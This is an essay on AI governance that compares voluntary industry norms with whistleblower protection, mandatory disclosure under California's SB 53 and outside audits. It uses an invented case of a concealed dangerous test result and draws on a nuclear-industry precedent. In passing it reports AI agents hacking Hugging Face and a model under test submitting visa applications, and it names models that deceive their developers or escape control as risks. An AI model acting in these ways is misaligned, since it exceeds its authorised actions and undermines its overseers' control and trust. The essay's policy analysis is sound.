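# Whistleblower Protection, Mandatory Disclosure and Outside Audits of AI Developers as Replacements for Voluntary Norms

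## What AI developers know that outsiders do not

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have largely written their own safety rules, tested their own models and decided how much of the results to publish. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since added legal duties, and the dispute now is over how far law can replace the companies' own norms. The three legal tools discussed most often are protection for employees who report dangers, duties to disclose, and checks by outside auditors, all of which are ways of getting information out of the companies.

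In a hypothetical case, a company is three weeks from releasing a new model when its testing team finds that the model can guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through most of the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. In its published safety rules, the company promised to add extra safeguards before releasing any model with that ability. The safeguards would take two months to build, and a competitor is about to launch. The executives decide that the test overstated the danger. They release the model on schedule and publish a report that reduces the finding to a sentence about better performance on biology questions.

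Perhaps thirty people know what happened: the testers and their manager, the staff who reviewed the release, the executives, and a lawyer or two. A customer can read the public report and try the model, but has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The public finds out only if someone leaks the finding or an outside researcher happens to reproduce it once the model is in use. A regulator knows little more unless the company files an honest report, an employee comes forward, or an outside tester saw the result and is free to talk about it.

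Federal agencies might have tried the model themselves. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the US government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The terms were still secret three months later, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the president to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

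### What stays inside the company

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, and has heavier duties. Four kinds of information held by these companies matter most.

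The invented case involves the results of dangerous-capability tests. Developers test whether a model can help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape its operators' control, and they report some of the results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities, tests and risks. The developer picks the tests, runs them and chooses the wording. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they made public in 2024. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures to reduce them. The scores rely on reports that the developers submitted, and they predate SB 53, so they are better evidence of what companies published when little required them to than of what they publish now. Bommasani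 and colleagues also emphasize that readers need to know how much time and access an outside tester had and whether the developer paid for the work.

Security breaches are even harder to see from outside. A thief can copy the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that are in effect the model. The thief can then run the model without the developer's safeguards, and customers notice nothing because the original stays in place. Bommasani and colleagues report that it was unclear whether leading developers used several protective practices at all, including access controls and insider threat detection.

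Companies also use models they have not released. Staff use them to write code, generate training data and evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls these uses "privileged tasks" because they shape the developer's own research and infrastructure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats internal use as a different kind of problem, because outsiders can examine a released model but not an internal one. To show that the law applies to an internal model, a regulator needs to know how much computing power was used in training, what the model can do and how staff use it, but it has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. California now requires large developers to write confidential summaries of the risks they find in internal use and send them to the state, and New York will require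 the same from January 2027.

The last kind is departures from the company's own rules. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it will assess and manage severe risks. It typically names thresholds of dangerous capability, the tests that show whether a model has reached them, and the safeguards the company will then put in place. Anyone can read the framework, but outsiders do not see the test logs, memos and meetings that show whether the company followed it. In the invented case, only about thirty people have that information.

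Bommasani and colleagues compare AI developers to energy companies, which understood more about their products' effect on the climate than they told policymakers. The comparison probably understates how hard it is for outsiders to learn what AI developers know. Climate scientists outside the industry could measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, but outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps private.

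### The promises so far

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about its safety conduct that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. (A company that misleads its customers or investors may still break some other law.) The main ones are these:

- July 2023, the White House commitments: seven companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on abilities and limits, as the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records.
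- From September 2023, company safety frameworks: METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve by March 2025. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, had introduced the idea.
- May 2024, the Seoul commitments: sixteen companies undertook to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
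- September 2026, the White House accord: President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

Much of what outsiders now know about frontier models comes from documents that companies first published under promises like these. Under these promises, though, each company judges what to withhold. In the Seoul text, signatories promise to be transparent with the public except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, and no one else is named to make that judgment. Signatories are also asked to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Some did not publish even the basic document, a safety framework. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier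 AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, still listed six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the Seoul promises an important step and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Sixteen months later, the California Legislature took a similar view in the findings that open SB 53. It credited the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

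### Three legal ways to get the information out

The tools differ in who has to do something, who learns what as a result, and what gets past them.

| Instrument | Who must act | Who learns what | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting | An employee, who chooses to speak; the employer must not punish the report | The authority or manager named in the law learns what that employee saw | Dangers that no employee notices or is willing to report |
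| Mandatory disclosure | The developer | The public or an agency learns the facts on the law's list, in the developer's words | Facts outside the list; tests that the developer never ran |
| Third-party audit | An independent body, with access that the developer grants or the law compels | The auditor sees records and models; others see as much of the findings as the rules allow | Whatever the auditor could not see or had no method to test |

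Protected reporting works by forbidding retaliation: dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment of a person for reporting a concern. In the invented case it would lower the price of speaking for some of the thirty people who know. It would not oblige any of them to speak, and a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not be sure which reports the law permits. (OpenAI's agreements with departing staff are the best-known example of such pressure.)

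Mandatory disclosure does not depend on an employee coming forward, but its value depends heavily on what developers must disclose. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state. Three require that harm has already happened, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. An alarming test result does not fall into any of these categories. A large developer would have to include it in the summary of risk assessments that it publishes with the model, in a transparency report, which the industry calls a system card. The developer writes that summary, subject to a ban on materially false or misleading statements. Incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports are all exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will instead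 publish anonymised annual accounts of the incidents and the employee reports.

A third-party audit is a check of a developer's claims or conduct by a body independent of that developer. Its value depends mostly on how much access the auditor has. An auditor who read the test logs and the minutes of the release decision would have caught the invented case in an afternoon, while one who received only the finished system card would have found nothing wrong with it. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to outside assessment but does not require an audit. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. As Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for laboratory staff, companies that sign it (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have, Meta has not) agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for new models, unless a model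 counts as no riskier than an earlier one.

### Two senses of "substitute"

Law can replace a voluntary norm with a rule, written by legislators or an agency, that applies regardless of what the company had promised. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

A law can also let a company write its own norm and then hold the company to it, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks. A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it, which in Kodama and Chen's reading makes its commitments legally binding. Each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The company still decides most of the framework's substance, because the California Legislature listed ten topics it must address but set no maximum level of risk for a model.

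The invented case comes out differently under the two. If the company is a large frontier developer in California, its executives broke the law in the case as described, because their framework promised safeguards that they did not build. If they had weakened the promise a month earlier, the same release might have been lawful, provided that the public report did not mislead. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company could not have weakened a rule written by legislators, though such a rule might have addressed the wrong danger or become outdated within a year. Enforceable promises also give a company some reason to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. Under either approach, a fine depends on the attorney general learning of the breach.

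### Three views

Defenders of voluntary norms hold that developers understand the risks best and can revise a norm in weeks, whereas a statute takes years and may make a mistake hard to correct. The Trump administration leans toward this view. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the president himself uses the term "self-policing" for what he wants from the industry.

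Supporters of mandatory disclosure and protected reporting argue that because developers know the most about their models, the law should require them to disclose what they know and protect employees who report what the company withholds. SB 53 largely reflects this view. It leaves most decisions about a model to the developer, on the expectation that a company will behave better if it must explain itself publicly and its informed employees are free to contradict it.

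Others think disclosure is not enough and want developers to be required to accept outside audits. Some of their proposals would also set federal safety standards. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours required audits for every frontier developer, told AP that oversight is getting harder as the models grow more powerful. In early December 2026, bills and drafts containing several of these ideas were circulating in Congress. Lawmakers had not agreed which ideas to keep or whether a federal law should override the states' rules.

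## The case for voluntary industry norms

The White House is the most powerful defender of letting AI companies set their own safety rules. On 29 September 2026, the day he signed a voluntary accord with six of them, President Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology and said the United States was "leading by a lot". He saw little need for new law because "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The same day, Vice President Vance spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

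The companies' position is less firm than that of the administration, which mostly defends norms instead of law. In the accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies hold every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", but they also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. AP reported in December that many AI leaders had said publicly this autumn that governments could play a crucial role. Much of the industry thus defends norms until the law is ready.

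### Why developers might write better rules

A developer's staff train the model, test it and see what went wrong with the versions that were never released. A legislator who wants a rule on biological risk has to ask them which tests are informative and what a safeguard costs. Their knowledge is a good reason to let developers draft the rules, but a much weaker reason to let them judge their own compliance, because the people who know most about a model also gain most from releasing it. The executives in the invented case knew about the dangerous test result and released the model anyway.

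Norms can also change faster than statutes. In mid-September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face, House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed. The House then had one week left before a break until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The accord, which has a clause on models that hack, followed two weeks later.

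Speed matters most while nobody is sure which tests work. Anthropic made this argument in a July 2024 letter to California state senator Scott Wiener about SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The company warned that safety practices were too new to prescribe by law and that the state could be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Suppose a legislature had required developers in 2023 to test for biological risk with a fixed set of exam questions. The test would measure recall and reveal little about whether a model can coach someone through laboratory work, but developers would still be running it and could cite the result in court.

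A law can avoid this problem by requiring tests without specifying which ones. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, largely works this way. The argument is therefore a strong one against writing technical standards into statute, but it barely applies to protecting employees who report dangers, because that protection doesn't prescribe any tests.

Another argument for voluntary norms is that binding rules would be costly, and some fear that foreign rivals will not bear the same costs. Trump wrote on 14 September that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), a defence of the accord in the conservative outlet Townhall, adds that heavy rules would stifle startups and raise prices, but gives no figures. Hallas's *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (2026) reports that some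 critics suspect the push for safety rules is meant to sideline US firms that favour open models, which anyone can download.

Fixed compliance costs weigh more on small firms, though SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large developers. The argument that mandates would help foreign rivals is harder to assess. A safeguard that takes two months to build delays a release by two months whether a statute or a promise requires it. A voluntary safeguard is less of a competitive burden mainly because the company can drop it when a rival gets close, which is also the main reason to distrust it.

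### How a norm can hold without law

A company has reason to keep a promise when it would gain less from breaking it than it expects to lose, which is the loss from being discovered multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose the company in the invented case would gain $200 million by releasing its model early, and its executives put the chance of discovery at 5%. Discovery would have to cost the company more than $4 billion to deter them. If the chance were 50%, that threshold would fall to $400 million. Whistleblower protection and disclosure duties raise the chance of discovery, so they could strengthen voluntary norms as well as replace them.

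According to Townhall, the loss would come from lawsuits, departing customers, collapsing trust and investor backlash. Customers can leave, and a company that sells to banks and hospitals depends on their trust. But customers mostly punish a model that fails them, and the victims of a pathogen may never have bought anything from the company. Investor pressure is also limited, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while the damage from a catastrophe could far exceed the value of the company.

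Outside victims can sue, and their lawsuits can give a voluntary norm some legal force. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent look at what careful companies in the same trade do, so a plaintiff can cite a developer's failure to run a check that its rivals run. An industry also can't escape liability by agreeing to do very little. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm, and its tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. A US appeals court held the company liable even though most tug operators didn't supply radios. But lawsuits come only after the harm, and the victims have to trace it to the company's conduct.

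Staff can act earlier, and they are hard to replace. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. But they used their power to restore an executive, not to enforce a safety rule. A single resignation has less effect. WLRN recounts that an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". The warning added to the pressure on lawmakers but did not impose obligations on anyone.

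Rivals are best qualified to judge one another's work. Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to set standards, which Elon Musk described as "generally grading each other's homework". However, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that joint standard-setting may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

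Fear of legislation may motivate companies more than any of these. More than seven in ten voters prefer candidates who back stricter AI guardrails, according to a Quinnipiac University poll that Eastland cites in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January. Companies that want to avoid legislation therefore have good reason to behave well now. The president's promise never to stifle the industry weakens that incentive, as does his administration's opposition to state bills such as Utah's.

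### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump, whose preferred name for AI is "super intelligence," signed the one-page accord with several technology executives. According to a later version of the same Associated Press report, they were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch that day but did not sign.

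On 3 December the signatories met members of the president's AI task force and agreed on the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines.

| Term | What each company undertakes | What the term leaves open | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | What to measure, and what result should stop a release | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
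| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix problems | The team's size, rank and power to delay a launch | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Obtain independent assessments of whether the controls work | Who the auditor is, what it may see, and who reads its findings | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | Who counts as independent | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

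The auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are meant to do. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak set of controls works as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor and no single testing method. None of the four terms requires a company to publish the findings or send them to the government.

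The auditor clause is a change of policy. Eastland writes that Trump's officials had distrusted the groups best able to do such audits, because many of the groups' staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. The clause changes less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to bring in independent evaluators.

The document has no legal weight. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but the text describes the four layers as things companies "should" do. The signatories state that they are "committed to doing this", which might matter if a regulator or investor accused one of them of misleading the public. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press he was sceptical of so much faith in self-policing. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought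 the accord balanced regulation with the room companies need to innovate, including on safety.

The government has since backed it with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Its four leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October the force was telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

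Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's judgment that the December meeting "adds heft" to the accord. That seems partly right. A deadline makes a broken promise easier to spot, provided the company has to show someone outside what it did. But the White House announcement, as CNA reports it, includes no penalty for missing a deadline.

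### The nuclear precedent

The best precedent for voluntary industry norms comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that same year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

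The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. Engineers and managers from other utilities serve on the team alongside INPO staff. They watch people work, go through the plant's records and give it a rating from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows the industry's chief executives how the plants compare. Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known study of INPO, thought the embarrassment of a poor rating in front of peers was much of the reason plants improved.

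Nuclear utilities also have financial reasons to follow the standards of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They insure their plants through a mutual company they own, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute, and can owe more than $100 million per reactor. A serious accident at any plant would also bring new regulation and public hostility to all of them. Each utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how the others train their operators.

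Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO can't take all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, tightened its own requirements over the same years.

AI developers share only some of these conditions. There are few developers, and a scandal at one hurts the others. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, legislators proposed bills that would bind the whole industry. The developers also have the beginnings of a common body in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and good practice. The forum does not inspect or rate its members. No law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI, and the developers have no mutual insurer that could charge a careless member more. The six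 signatories could create much of this by contract, through a joint inspectorate and a pooled fund for damages, but the accord contains neither.

Competition is probably the hardest difference to remove. In 1979 most US utilities were local monopolies with regulated prices, so a plant manager lost little by showing a visitor from another state how the plant worked. An OpenAI engineer on an inspection team at Anthropic would see a rival's next product. Hiring an outside auditor avoids that problem, but the inspectors would no longer be people who do the same job every day as those they inspect.

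Critics of the comparison point out that INPO has always worked alongside the NRC, which keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down. Rees's account of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how much the NRC's authority mattered. INPO's evaluators criticised the plant's management for years, to little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and closed the plant. INPO then condemned the management in a letter to the utility's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

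Defenders of voluntary norms can reply that the NRC had licensed Three Mile Island too. Kemeny's commission found that the agency had concentrated on equipment and compliance with detailed rules, and neglected the training and management failures that INPO later took up. This is a good argument against relying on a regulator alone. Defenders can add that AI companies already answer to the courts, the FTC and the states. But neither point identifies anyone who could order an AI developer to shut down a model, as the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down. No US agency licenses frontier models, and a developer that breaks its safety framework in California risks only a fine.

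The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would partly fill that gap. According to WLRN, a new official would license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anyone who wants an INPO for AI has good reason to support such a power.

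## The case for mandatory disclosure and protected reporting

A power to suspend a company's AI development, like the one in the Frontier Act, is of little use to an official who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Supporters of mandatory disclosure and protected reporting want first to make sure officials learn about problems, without asking legislators to decide which tests a developer should run or how safe a model must be.

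### How a duty to disclose protects employees

No federal law gives private-sector employees general protection for reporting wrongdoing. For staff at AI developers, the most important protection is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most leading developers are headquartered there. It forbids an employer to punish an employee for telling the government or a manager about something the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, identifies the lack of coverage for dangers that break no law as the section's main gap.

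That gap matters because few laws cover AI. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They complained that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025).

Suppose the invented case had happened before SB 53, and one of the testers had told the state about the pathogen result. The company had broken its published promise, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company can breach its safety policy without breaking any law. The company might therefore have been free to fire the tester.

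A disclosure law closes much of the gap in four steps:

1. The law requires the developer to publish its safety framework, comply with it, and report certain incidents to the state.
2. A misleading statement about risk, an unreported incident or a breach of the framework therefore becomes illegal.
3. An employee who reports any of these is now reporting a violation of law, so the general whistleblower statute applies.
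4. The state learns of the danger from that report, although no official had to write a technical standard beforehand.

If lying about compliance with a safety framework is illegal, existing whistleblower protections apply to anyone who reports the lie. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published while SB 53 was still before the California legislature, makes this argument for a law at any level of government. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the argument applies to the California statute, which also protects a narrower group of safety staff who report a catastrophic risk without pointing to a violation.

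The protection extends only as far as what the company has published. The tester in the invented case can point to a specific promise to add safeguards. If the framework had promised only to "consider appropriate measures", the tester would have to argue that the public report was misleading. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so executives who sincerely thought the test overstated the danger might qualify. The tester would still have some protection, because section 1102.5 covers employees who had reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, even if it did not.

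### What the California Report recommended

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked the scholars Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a group that would advise the state on what to do instead. The group's California Report, published in June 2025, took no position on any bill. It summed up its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that policymakers should draw on what developers know, then give other people ways to check it.

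Bommasani and colleagues recommended public disclosure of how developers obtain training data, manage safety and security, test models before release and track their use afterwards. Companies' terms of service often forbid the kind of testing that exposes flaws, so the group also favoured a legal safe harbour for outside researchers, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in March 2024. The group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report risks in good faith, as well as those who report illegality. It also wanted a government system for collecting reports of harm, and cited the confidential system for reporting safety incidents that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator.

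Their main reason was that experts disagree about how soon AI could cause catastrophic harm. A government could choose useless rules by acting early or act too late by waiting for proof. Disclosure produces evidence that helps in either case. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that reports from developers would let policymakers design better-targeted rules later.

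The group also cited two historical examples. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which left smokers less informed and ended in expensive litigation. Seat belts show that a safety rule need not spoil a product, but also that such rules can take years to arrive. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the US government took almost a decade to require belts in new cars. Finally, the group expected disclosure to change competition, because a company that skimps on safety will stand out if outsiders can see and verify each company's safety measures.

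The tobacco case is better evidence of the damage secrecy does than of what a disclosure law would have prevented. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call transparency "often insufficient" without some means of verification. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations, but also lists what amendments had changed. They kept most of the disclosure requirements but removed much of the verification. The amendments cut independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors, and they made assessments of risk from internal use confidential.

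### An agreement between opponents

Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047 before and after its veto. But in October 2024 they jointly proposed transparency measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Both were unsure whether AI would matter about as much as the word processor or surpass humans in general ability. They argued that without better information, the public could not sensibly decide whether to regulate AI or what to regulate.

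They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

- A developer would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one. A federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its safety case, meaning its explanation of why a model will not cause a catastrophe. The company could redact sensitive parts and would not need a regulator's approval.
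- Employees would have whistleblower protections, with the final version of SB 1047 as the starting point.

The first measure goes further than SB 53. In the hypothetical case, the public would have heard about the pathogen result when the testers found it, before the executives decided whether to release the model. Disclosure would not have forced the executives to wait, but they would have known they were deciding under public scrutiny.

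Ball and Kokotajlo chose transparency partly because they thought it had less downside than other rules and was more likely to win wide support. The prediction about support has held up fairly well. Ball later joined the Trump administration's science and technology office. A paper from before that move, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. A duty to publish a company-wide safety framework fits that approach well.

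### The chance that someone reports

Suppose that twenty of the people who know about the test result in the invented case had no part in the decision to release the model, and that each reports it to the state with probability q, independently of the others. One employee stays silent with probability 1 − q, and n employees all stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one reports is therefore

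1 − (1 − q)^n.

With n = 20, the chance is about 33% if q = 2% and about 88% if q = 10%. These values of q are only illustrative, but they show why supporters expect so much from legal protection. If it raised q to 10%, the state would probably hear about the problem, even though each employee would still be very likely to keep quiet.

The company has some control over n. If it lets only five people see the result, the chance at q = 10% falls to 41%.

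The assumption that employees decide independently is a more serious problem. The twenty employees have the same employer, may have signed the same confidentiality agreement, and all saw what happened to the last colleague who complained. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they are all too frightened to report, and a 50% chance that they feel safe enough for each to report with probability 20%. The average q is still 10%, but the chance of a report is now half of 1 − 0.8^20, or about 49%. Shared fear lowers the figure because nobody reports in the bad case, while in the good case somebody would probably have reported even if each employee's probability were only 10%.

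Fear of retaliation and doubt about the government's response are both shared deterrents to reporting. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, cite a survey of employees at frontier developers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a support organisation that Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. A competent state office might reduce that doubt, which a law against retaliation does not address.

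SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, far less than the $200 million that the invented company expects to gain from an early release. If every report led to the maximum fine for one violation, the expected fine would be about $330,000 at a 33% chance of detection and $880,000 at 88%. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which would still have been too small to offset the expected gain.

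The fine alone therefore deters very little, so supporters have to rely on the other losses that follow discovery, such as lawsuits, departing customers and stricter laws. To outweigh a $200 million gain, those losses would have to exceed about $600 million at a 33% chance of discovery, or $230 million at 88%, both far below the $4 billion needed at 5%. But an employee's report to California's attorney general is exempt from the public records law, so customers and investors may hear nothing unless the state sues. The model gives the chance that the state finds out, which may be much higher than the chance that the public does.

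### How cheap the approach is

Supporters often say this approach costs little, and for whistleblower protection they are largely right. Bullock and Arnold note that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill of May 2025, would impose no affirmative duties on companies. An employer would comply by not retaliating. Even Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Bullock and Arnold describe as libertarian-minded, reacted favourably to the whistleblower terms of SB 53.

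Disclosure takes more work, since a company has to prepare and update the required documents, and other jurisdictions have their own forms. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies already produce much of this information internally. California also accepts an ordinary system card as the required report if it contains the right information. That answers the objection about workload for a company like OpenAI, which published system cards before any law required them. A developer starting from nothing would have more work to do, but the public would also learn more from its disclosures.

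Mandatory disclosure also carries a constitutional risk. US courts are more willing to uphold a duty to disclose facts, such as a model's release date, than a duty to publish opinions, because the First Amendment limits how far the government can compel speech. A company might challenge a duty to publish its assessment of whether a model could contribute to more than fifty deaths, since that is partly a matter of judgement.

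One worry is that a rival could hire away an engineer and then claim that the engineer's disclosures of trade secrets were whistleblowing. LawAI takes this seriously, and adds that a law protecting every disclosure would weaken the incentive to do research. The usual answer is to protect only reports made inside the company or in confidence to the government. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already gives immunity to a person who reveals a secret confidentially to an official, but solely to report a suspected violation of law. A disclosure duty would make a company's false statement a violation, so it seems to give an employee who reports one both protection against retaliation and immunity for handing over the documents that prove it.

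SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but the company must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Bommasani and colleagues add that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive commercial information to the government, provided the government keeps it secure. But the company chooses what to redact, and readers of the public version can't compare it with the full text, though an investigator can do so later.

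The security objection is that a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help someone reproduce it. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general descriptions of risks and hold back specific vulnerabilities until the companies have had time to fix them. They believe the industry is so secretive that it could disclose much more without giving up security or commercial advantage. That is plausible for the first disclosures, since an attacker learns little about how to use a model from a statement that it has passed a biological risk threshold, but it becomes less plausible as the requests get more detailed. Confidential reports also give the state new secrets to protect, which is why SB 53 allows only officials who need the summaries on internal use to see them.

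The approach puts only a light burden on developers, partly because other people bear some of it. Ganz and Koch object that SB 53 mostly requires incident reports only after harm has occurred, so an earlier warning about a released model may depend on an employee willing to risk a career. The state also needs staff who can tell whether an alarming report is correct. Ganz and Koch report that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert, which is a small start.

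### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its own proposals changed considerably within a year. In July 2025 it asked for a "lightweight and flexible" law that would require only the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they followed it and release a system card with each model. As in its letter about SB 1047, the company opposed rigid government standards, this time arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months.

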